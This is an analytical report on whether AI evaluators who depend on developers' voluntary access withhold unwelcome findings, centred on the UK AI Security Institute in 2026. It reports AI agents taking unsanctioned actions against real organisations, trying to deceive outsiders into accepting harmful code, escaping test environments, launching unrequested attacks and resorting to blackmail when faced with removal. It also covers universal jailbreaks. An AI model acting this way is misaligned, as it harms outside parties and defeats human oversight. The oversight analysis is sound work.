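# Voluntary access to AI models and the publication of findings developers do not want

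## How dependence on a developer's permission could keep findings unpublished

Several organisations outside the AI companies test new AI models for dangers. Some are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), which does research and has no regulatory powers, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce. Others, such as METR and Apollo Research, are private. Much of their work is pre-deployment testing, done before a developer releases a model. They can mostly do this only with the developer's consent, and the developer can decline next time.

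An evaluator that wants to test a developer's next model has a reason not to embarrass that developer. The findings most at risk of going unpublished are those that could reduce the developer's sales, damage its reputation or lead to tighter regulation. It is much harder to establish whether evaluators withhold such findings than to show that they have a motive to, because unpublished results leave little trace.

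### What an agreement gives and what a law gives

Under a voluntary access agreement, a developer lets an outside body test a model or see internal information, and can end the arrangement or decline to renew it. The outside body can get far more access than a customer. The AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what good testing needs: a "helpful-only" version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and fine-tuning (further training on tasks the evaluator picks). The institute also wanted the developer's internal test results and regular technical discussions with the developer's testers.

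AISI cannot compel developers to give it access to their models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the institute as "not a regulator". Its research would depend on access that leading companies had pledged, and it would share its results "as appropriate". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across the field, such access rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. Each developer negotiates a separate confidential contract with each evaluator, which sets the scope, access and publication rights.

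A statutory information power is a legal power to demand documents, data or access, with a penalty for refusal. The EU AI Act contains one for general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, notes that the Act mentions access through APIs (the interfaces that let software query a model) and further technical means, including source code. A draft rule would add the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. European law also requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, as NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, observed in its report on access to AI systems. A developer subject to powers like these cannot lawfully respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model, though the regulator may still choose not to publish its findings for reasons of its own.

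### Two kinds of unwelcome finding

Some findings concern human influence, meaning people's ability to shape decisions, institutions and their own beliefs by their own judgment. For example, a trial might find that people who discuss a tax proposal with a chatbot drift towards whichever side it argues, and mostly don't notice. Another study might find that office staff have relied on a system's advice for so long that they no longer check it. In both cases, the product may be working as its developer intended, and the user may be pleased with it.

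Other findings concern human oversight, which is people's ability to see what an AI system does, and to correct or stop it. AISI has published an example, an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions. (An agent is an AI system that carries out actions on its own.)

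AISI's remit covered both kinds from the start. The UK government's list of subjects for evaluation included persuasion, manipulation and effects on democracy, as well as a system's ability to deceive human operators, replicate on its own and adapt to attempts to intervene.

Some findings probably hurt a developer more than others. IT Pro notes that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped testing environments and breached outside organisations, so an evaluator who reports something similar is describing a kind of problem the developer has already made public. A finding that a product changes people's beliefs or makes them reliant on it is closer to the reasons people use the product, and a developer may find the problem harder to fix than a security hole. This is an inference from developers' commercial interests. If it is right, deterrence should be more common in research on influence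 than in research on oversight.

### How a finding disappears without suppression

In the crudest case, a company blocks a finished report. Findings can also be lost in subtler ways that leave less evidence.

Evaluators may never investigate some questions, which leaves no report for anyone to leak. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers share non-public information, the assessments concentrate on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks and on deception by the model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers limit what evaluators can learn about a model's effects on society. Researchers who test public products can face restrictions too. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, points out that a company can restrict the accounts they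 need, and that many companies block certain requests to keep researchers from finding problems.

An evaluator may get a clear result and then soften the wording when reporting it. For example, they might change "The system manipulated users" to "the system showed persuasive tendencies in some settings". Both sentences may be defensible, but a reader who sees only the second cannot know that the first existed.

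Delay can do similar damage, because AI products change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If an evaluator holds a finding for six months, the developer may be able to reply truthfully that it has since replaced the model.

An evaluator can also publish results without naming the models, calling them "Model A" and "Model B". This preserves the science and the general warning, but customers and legislators don't know which developer to hold accountable. Sometimes the evaluator is anonymous. Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessments without identifying the assessors, and Brundage and colleagues could not tell whether those assessors are free to discuss their work.

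Finally, the evaluator may share the result only in private, and there are good reasons to do so. The AI Safety Institute wanted testing windows long enough to report back to developers before release, when they can still fix a flaw. Brundage and colleagues recommend full reports for boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or a version with specified confidential or dangerous details removed for everyone else. For a failure of oversight, a private fix may provide most of the benefit. It provides less for a finding about influence, because the people whose judgment the product influences would need to know about it.

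### The claim of "implicit pressure"

Brundage and colleagues write in appendix F.8 of *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers take part in audits voluntarily and have substantial leverage over the terms, and that access to future models depends on a cooperative relationship. Assessors therefore "may face implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize continued access". They add that media backlash against reports of safety incidents could lead assessors to soften critical conclusions. They say other fields of audit have similar problems but partly contain them with mandatory audits, standard terms and regulatory oversight.

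The only source Brundage and colleagues cite in that passage is a May 2025 BBC story about an AI system that resorted to blackmail when faced with removal. The story is evidence that alarming results make headlines, but not that any assessor has softened a conclusion or any developer has withdrawn access over one. At the start of the appendix, they explain that they rely on direct experience and expertise where published sources are lacking. That deserves some weight, since the paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators. But it is hard to use as evidence, because they attach no particular experience to the claim and authorship of the paper does not imply agreement with every statement in it. Given this support, they are right to say only what "may" or "could" happen.

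*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes the same mechanism, drawing instead on Meredith Whittaker's 2021 account of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid results that might endanger future access, even if nobody censors them. The paper judges evaluators' independence by whether they can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue across model releases, and test adversarially without risking their access. Across twelve African evaluation projects, it found that evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence.

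That result is less informative than it looks about whether dependence on a developer's permission keeps findings unpublished. Secure access is part of the test, so an evaluator whose provider can cut it off scores lower by definition, whatever it publishes. The study shows which evaluators could feel pressure, but it was not designed to measure whether that pressure changed any finding.

### An illustrative model

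A little arithmetic helps to show when the pressure would matter. The numbers below are an illustration and nobody has measured them.

Suppose an institute values access to each future model at v = 1 and measures everything else in the same unit. It discounts the future by a factor of d = 0.9 per model, so access to the next model is worth 0.9 today, access to the one after that is worth 0.81, and so on. Publishing an unwelcome finding raises the probability that the institute loses access by p = 0.2.

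If the loss is permanent, the institute forgoes the whole series d·v + d²·v + d³·v + …, which adds up to d·v/(1 − d) = 9. The expected cost of publishing is then

p·d·v/(1 − d) = 0.2 × 9 = 1.8.

If the developer withholds only the next model, the expected cost is

p·d·v = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The institute publishes a finding if it is worth more than the expected loss of access. If a finding is worth 1, the same as access to one model, the institute publishes it when it fears losing one model but withholds it when it fears losing them all. It would also publish if it feared exclusion from three models, because the expected loss would be about 0.49. If the loss would be permanent, it would publish only if p were below one in nine.

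So the expected length of the exclusion makes a tenfold difference in this example, and there is little evidence about it. Bloomberg, in *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, reported a US government request of September 2026 that would have cut AISI off from new models pending an American review. The request lasted only weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But that was a government's decision, and nobody knows how long a developer's own displeasure would last.

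The institute also has a third, more tempting option, which is to publish a softened report. Suppose that softening keeps half the finding's value but lowers p from 0.2 to 0.02. Under permanent loss, the net value is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 for the blunt report, 0 for silence, and 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32 for the softened report, so the institute softens it. If v stands for the public benefit of testing future models, an entirely public-spirited director could make the same choice without timidity or bad faith.

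Refusing access also damages the developer's reputation, and it can only prevent the next finding, not retract one that is already public. When Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, the decision made the news and UK officials raised concerns about a protectionist shift, as IT Pro reported. If refusal would harm a developer more than the next critical report, the threat to refuse is not credible, and an institute that knows this can treat the probability of losing access as close to zero.

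That argument has limits, because a developer has options that would hurt it less than a public refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which worries some of the experts in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A company that replaces a strict evaluator with a lenient one can still announce that outsiders tested its model. It can also keep the strict evaluator but give it less time with the model.

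The institute's credibility gives it a reason to publish, because former staff may reveal a withheld finding or another laboratory may discover the same thing. Let q be the chance that a withheld finding comes out and k the damage to the institute if it does. The institute now publishes if the finding's value plus q·k exceeds the expected loss from losing access. With q = 0.3 and k = 3, the finding worth 1 becomes worth publishing even under permanent loss of access (1.9 against 1.8). And k could be large. The AI Safety Institute bases much of its case for outside testing on the evaluator's independence and freedom from conflicts of interest, and an evaluator known for withholding bad news has little to offer a government or a developer that wants a believable clean report. This safeguard works only when there is a finding to expose, so q is close to zero for questions that nobody investigated.

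### What voluntary access has going for it

The most obvious advantage of voluntary access is speed. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) was formed from a predecessor body in November 2023 and had carried out several pre-deployment tests within about a year. It estimated that its quickest automated testing took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and its most intensive testing several weeks. Legislation is slower. Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois passed an audit requirement in July 2026 that takes effect in 2028, and that California's new framework for licensing verification organisations does not require any developer to use one. Without voluntary access, outsiders would not see the models companies release in the meantime until the public does.

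Companies sometimes grant access without being legally required to. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026, although "no one was forcing" it to, as Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Because access was voluntary, OpenAI could also decide how much of that pledge to keep.

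One argument for voluntary access is that it can go deeper, because a company will show a trusted outsider what it would never publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public. METR, which has employee-like access at Anthropic, will publish the results of its risk assessments. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) supports the view that deeper access makes testing more rigorous, but notes that it also creates a small risk of leaks and strains the company's staff. A company will presumably accept these drawbacks more willingly for an evaluator it has chosen. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, adds that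 developers can bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce a useful signal. That is true, but it also lets the developer decide the timing and depth. If the EU's draft rule on employee-level access survives, deep access will not be limited to voluntary arrangements.

It is harder to legislate for candour than for access to documents. An engineer who thinks of the evaluator as a colleague may mention an awkward result that no document request would have named, but would probably answer a regulator through a lawyer. This is plausible, though none of these bodies has measured it. However, people speak freely partly because they expect some of what they say to stay private, so the evaluator may learn more but be able to publish a smaller share of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that third-party evaluation is especially valuable because evaluators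 have no commercial or contractual ties to developers, but a voluntary access agreement creates a contractual tie.

### What would show deterrence

Showing deterrence requires evidence that an evaluator dropped, softened, delayed or anonymised a finding, or kept it private, because it feared losing access. A developer that refuses access after a critical report may be retaliating, but the evaluator was not deterred from publishing that report.

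The best evidence would be an internal draft that is blunter than the published report, along with correspondence or testimony that the change was made to protect future access. Before it receives a model, the AI Safety Institute writes down its methods, a draft report and the headline claims it expects, a practice it compares to preregistration in science. Anyone with access to that document could compare it with the final report and see whether a test was missing.

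Without documents, comparisons can still provide some evidence. Evaluators can test some models without permission because the developers have made the weights public. If a team promptly publishes blunt findings that name those models, but publishes late or vaguely about models it can test only with permission, deterrence is a plausible explanation. A rise in unwelcome findings after a law gave evaluators access without the developer's permission would also suggest deterrence.

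Timing alone is very weak evidence that a developer withheld a model to punish an organisation for publishing. AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 after it had published on the behaviour of Mythos 5, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Anthropic told AISI no organisation outside the US had the model.

Even a real gap in the published record has several innocent explanations, and they differ in what ought to be missing.

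| If the reason is | What should be missing |
|---|---|
| Security | Details that would help an attacker, whoever the developer is; the general conclusion stays |
| Trade secrets | Facts about architecture, training and computing power; conclusions about effects on users stay |
| Mandate | A whole subject, for every developer, including those whose permission nobody needs |
| Capacity | Slow and expensive tests, whether the likely result flatters the developer or hurts it |
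| Deterrence | Damaging results in particular, and mainly about developers that control future access |

Limited capacity is an underrated reason for missing findings. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety evaluation employs only a few hundred people full-time, and testing windows often shrink to days, which is too short to study how people's beliefs or habits change over months. They also accept that some information is too dangerous to publish for security reasons, but judge that this explains only part of what goes unpublished.

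Trade secrets are especially hard to separate from unwelcome findings. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A redaction that protects a real secret may therefore also remove an unwelcome finding.

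Evaluators partly write their own mandates. The AI Safety Institute chose its priority areas by asking where harm could be greatest and where a government could contribute most, and it regularly reviewed the list. An evaluator that expected trouble over a subject could leave it off its list, and this would look to outsiders like an ordinary decision about scope. A limited mandate therefore rules out fear of losing access as the explanation only if someone else set the limit, or if the evaluator set it before it had any access to lose.

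## The UK AI Security Institute: its reports on AI agents and its access to models

In August 2026 AISI published an embarrassing report about AI agents, and most of the incidents in it involved a model made by Anthropic. About four weeks later Anthropic released a successor to that model without letting AISI test it first. The events of 2026 mainly suggest that AISI lost its access because the US government wanted only American testers to have access to new American models until it had reviewed them. They give weaker support to the idea that AISI lost its access because of the report.

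### What AISI can ask for and what it publishes

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a committee of MPs on 13 October 2026 that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). He said AISI could not stop a company from releasing a model that AISI considered dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, told the same hearing that the whole system was voluntary for now.

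TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported that both companies told the MPs they would respond to a warning. OpenAI's representative said the company could pause a model's training or deployment, and Anthropic's said it would withdraw a model if AISI or the intelligence services brought convincing evidence of danger. Each company would presumably decide for itself whether the evidence was convincing.

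AISI relies on agreements with the main developers. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in July that the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Access can also include non-public tools and details of safeguards, which the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with sharing. But press reports in 2024 said that three of the four leading developers had not provided the pre-release access the institute had asked for.

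The terms on publication matter most for unwelcome findings. They might let a developer read a report in advance to correct facts, remove confidential details, or control the conclusions. Narayan and AISI describe the access that the agreements give but not these terms, so AISI's published reports are a better guide to its freedom to publish.

The government's promise that AISI would share results "as appropriate" leaves it wide discretion. The institute's post on its work with Anthropic and OpenAI says the work is meant to inform governments about risks and help developers secure their systems. A private report would serve both purposes. The post refers readers to the two companies' websites for an account of the work itself. This may be innocent, but it means the developers wrote the fuller public account of how outsiders found weaknesses in their products.

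AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology summarised the main findings in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Testers had got past the safeguards of every system, though protection varied between companies. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting round a model's safety rules) had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The headline findings did not name the companies with weaker protection, but a report on trends across an industry may not need to.

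Ministers have publicly set some limits on what AISI studies. In February 2025, Kyle announced the institute's new name in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said that its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias, but that their work did include how AI could undermine human control. If AISI publishes nothing on political bias in chatbots, this limit is enough to explain the gap, and there is no need to assume that AISI fears losing access to models.

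### Published criticism from April to August 2026

In April AISI published a test of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on general release. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete a 32-step simulation, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

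Findings like these alarm the public, but developers don't necessarily dislike them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's remarks about Mythos, in which he called it "incredible marketing" to announce that you have built a bomb and then offer to sell the shelter. An official statement that a model is unusually good at hacking also advertises to buyers that it is unusually capable. Publishing such a result is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator would publish one the developer didn't want.

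In the other half of the GPT-5.5 tests, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak after six hours of work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that in its own tests the launch version blocked every severe cyber jailbreak it had verified. AISI could not properly test that version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that relying on a developer's word was no longer acceptable for models that pose risks to national security, and that no developer should decide alone whether to release a model. He also acknowledged that the updated safeguards might be sound.

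AISI disclosed the jailbreak, though an institute anxious to please OpenAI would have had good reason to keep quiet about it. But OpenAI changed the safeguards after AISI had tested them, which shows how a developer can weaken a finding without altering the report.

The August report was more serious. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI carried out 122 cybersecurity test runs with agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (about 8%), eWeek reported. Seventeen involved Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts depend on how many runs each model had, and one run can contain several actions, so they do not by themselves show that Mythos 5 is eight times as likely to misbehave.

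Some of the agents dealt with real people and systems outside the test. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive outsiders into accepting harmful code. The attempt failed, and AISI identified no real-world harm. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that detect and block hacking attempts) to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers use the models under different conditions, so the 8% figure can't be assumed to hold for them.

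This was a finding about human oversight, and AISI published it, with the names of both models, within nine days of the last test. AISI wrote bluntly that some agents had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations", according to The Indian Express. Narayan was gentler to the companies in his statement to the newspaper, referring to "two leading frontier AI models" and pointing out that the public could not use the versions AISI had tested.

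Still, AISI risked less by publishing than it might seem. The agents had approached people outside the institute, so the incident could easily have become public even if AISI had not published. That would have damaged AISI severely, because the agents had crossed the boundaries of its own tests. Both companies had also just made similar admissions. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that, during a test, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and reported three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

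### September and October 2026: models that AISI did not get

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a limited group of approved partners. According to TNW, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for testing, that comparable American organisations had, and that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The press reports of 2024 seem to conflict with that last claim. IT Pro made a narrower claim, that AISI had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

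Anthropic declined to comment on its reasons. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report, adds that some British officials suspected a request from the US administration but had no confirmation. It also says Anthropic stated that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

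AISI's director gave its account in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. According to the extract in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the director wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" when it released Mythos 5.1 that no organisation outside the US had access. Bloomberg, in a story that NDTV Profit ran as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation. The two accounts are compatible, because telling AISI that no organisation outside the US had access does not explain why Anthropic limited access in that way.

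On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request, saying that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

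AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release at the start of September. If that policy applied to every model, the simplest explanation is that American testers went first with Astra and finished early enough for AISI to test it before release. AISI would then get a model before release only if the developer left enough time after the American review.

AISI published its results on Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 28 September, less than a month after the model's launch and while AISI's future access was still in doubt. The tests were full simulations, again with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

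On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said ministers had negotiated for several weeks with the US government and the developers to keep the institute's access, including at a meeting the King hosted in Scotland. Bloomberg described the result as a reversal of the American policy. Asked whether it would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He did not list all the models, as The Indian Express noted, so his announcement did not show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

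### Did publication cost AISI its access?

The case for retaliation rests on more than timing. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the August report, and its developer was the one that withheld a model the following month. OpenAI, whose model accounted for the other two, let AISI test Astra. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if developers punished AISI in proportion to their embarrassment.

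But the rest of the year does not fit that pattern.

| AISI publishes (2026) | Access afterwards |
|---|---|
| April: Mythos Preview's hacking ability; a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | In July, AISI tests Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the developers' cyber classifiers off |
| August: unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before release but does not get Mythos 5.1 |
| 28 September: unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulation | In October, AISI tests the "latest generation", including Gemini 4 Argon |

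OpenAI's case is the more informative of the two because AISI published a jailbreak of one of its models in April and the misconduct of another in August, and OpenAI still provided its next flagship model before launch. The US government caused the interruption later in September, which applied to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic's decision also affected organisations that had not criticised the company. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not have Mythos 5.1 either, according to TNW. It had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5, after months of talks, so it could hardly have angered Anthropic with a report on that model. If Anthropic had wanted to punish only AISI, it would have had no reason to withhold Mythos 5.1 from every other foreign organisation. The US government had also taken an interest in these models before the August report, and in June it temporarily barred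 foreign users from Mythos 5 and its sibling Fable 5.

The American preference is enough to explain the main facts. Anthropic may also have followed it more readily because AISI had become a nuisance, and a rule that applies to all foreigners would help hide that motive, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

TNW suggested waiting for Anthropic's next frontier model. If AISI received that model before release, Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception. The test was sensible, but the next launch, Opus 5.5, fell under the White House's reported request, so its absence from AISI would not show what Anthropic itself wanted.

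The timing of the Astra results is the best evidence on whether AISI held anything back. AISI published them while British ministers were trying to win back early access to American models, including OpenAI's. An institute that put access first would have waited until the ministers had succeeded. AISI may have dropped or softened other findings without outsiders knowing, but it clearly did not have a general policy of silence while its access was at risk.

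The American request may even have weakened the incentive to stay quiet about developers, because their goodwill is worth less to an institute that may lose access anyway. In the earlier illustration, an institute that feared permanent exclusion faced an expected loss of 1.8 from publishing, so it withheld a finding worth 1. Suppose there is also a 10% chance with each model that the institute loses access for good for political reasons, whatever it publishes. The value of each future model is then discounted by a factor of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 instead of 0.9. The whole series is worth 0.81/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.26, and the expected loss from publishing falls to 0.2 × 4.26 ≈ 0.85. This is less than the finding is worth, so the institute publishes.

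But AISI now also has to worry about the goodwill of the American government. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. TNW explains that, on this view, foreign institutes that depend on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If American officials came to see AISI's reports that way, AISI might lose access to every American developer's models at once after publishing a critical report.

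The critical reports that AISI published on named models in 2026 covered hacking, safeguards and agents that exceeded their instructions. AISI also researches persuasion, but its candour about agents is weak evidence that it would report that a named product was changing its users' political views.

### The debate about a legal right to test

The Labour Party won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. More than a year later, the government had not introduced a bill, and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the delay.

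Ministers defended voluntary testing mainly by arguing that it worked. In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported that he cared more about safety outcomes than about any particular mechanism, and would consider legislation if the existing arrangements stopped protecting the public. The government has also argued that regulating the uses of AI through existing watchdogs leaves more room for innovation.

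The first of these arguments soon looked weaker, because within weeks AISI had missed a major model. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had already asked Narayan on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Five days later the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the withheld Anthropic model with the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Burnham replied in general terms that AI posed risks to national security and could also help to reduce them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

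In response to the missing model, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, recommended a statutory body that could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that one body for every sector might lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as health care and legal services.

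At the October hearing, the developers disagreed about regulation. Anthropic's representative, Liam Booth-Smith, said that rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's representative preferred to talk about standards, and Meta's welcomed Britain's reliance on existing sectoral regulators, as Infobae reported. So the two companies that AISI had criticised most sharply were more open to regulation than the other two. But a company can support binding rules and still oppose a duty to hand over unreleased models.

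Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, went further in *Guardrails for growth*, its report of 18 November 2026. The MPs listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework. They concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, they called for such a bill in the next parliamentary session and for a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification of safety claims and delay or prohibit deployment.

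The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted and independent technical body. Keeping AISI separate from the new regulator addresses this objection. But if only the regulator had the power to obtain models, AISI's researchers would still need developers' permission for their own work, and would still have the same reason to avoid offending them. A law could avoid this by letting the regulator demand access on AISI's behalf.

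A British law probably would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 either. Anthropic initially offered the model only to vetted American organisations, so a duty to submit models before their release in Britain would not have applied. A broader duty, covering models that nobody in Britain can use yet, would be difficult to enforce against a company based abroad and might require the company to break American export controls. The MPs note that most of the advanced developers have their headquarters in the US and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Britain's leverage is its market, because it could refuse to let a company sell a model there until AISI had tested it. This would stop a developer from punishing AISI by withholding a model that it wanted to sell in Britain, but it would help much less if the US government had decided to withhold the model.

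The government had taken no such step by the beginning of December. In his October speech Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the plans, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In September Alex Sobel, a backbench Labour MP, introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligent AI. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill concerns prohibition and the monitoring of precursors, and is not a government measure.

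On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". At his request, AISI published its briefing letter to him. In the letter, AISI warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham proposed an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. In the UK, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report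 serious attacks within 24 hours. His announcement included no requirement for developers to give AISI their models.

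## Research on persuasion and reliance: who holds the data and who publishes

AISI's researchers have shown that named AI products can change people's political opinions, using models that anyone could buy or download. Outsiders have a much harder time finding out how these products affect the people who use them every day. The best evidence is in conversation logs, which the developers hold, so the public mostly learns what developers choose to report.

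### AISI's experiments on persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular position, and then rated it again. The persuasive effect was the difference, in points on a 100-point scale, between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

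The team tested 19 models on 707 issues and named the models. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. In a follow-up to the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

OpenAI probably had most reason to dislike the comparison between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that an automated fact-checker rated accurate was 12.5 points lower. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. They could measure the effect of OpenAI's update from outside, but could not tell what OpenAI had changed.

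The work does not seem to have needed any developer's permission. The team could download and retrain the open models, which came from the Qwen and Llama families. It used the closed models as their developers sold them. It also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a version of GPT-4o that predicted which of several replies would be most persuasive. OpenAI could perhaps have closed the researchers' accounts, but the project did not depend on any unreleased model that OpenAI could withhold.

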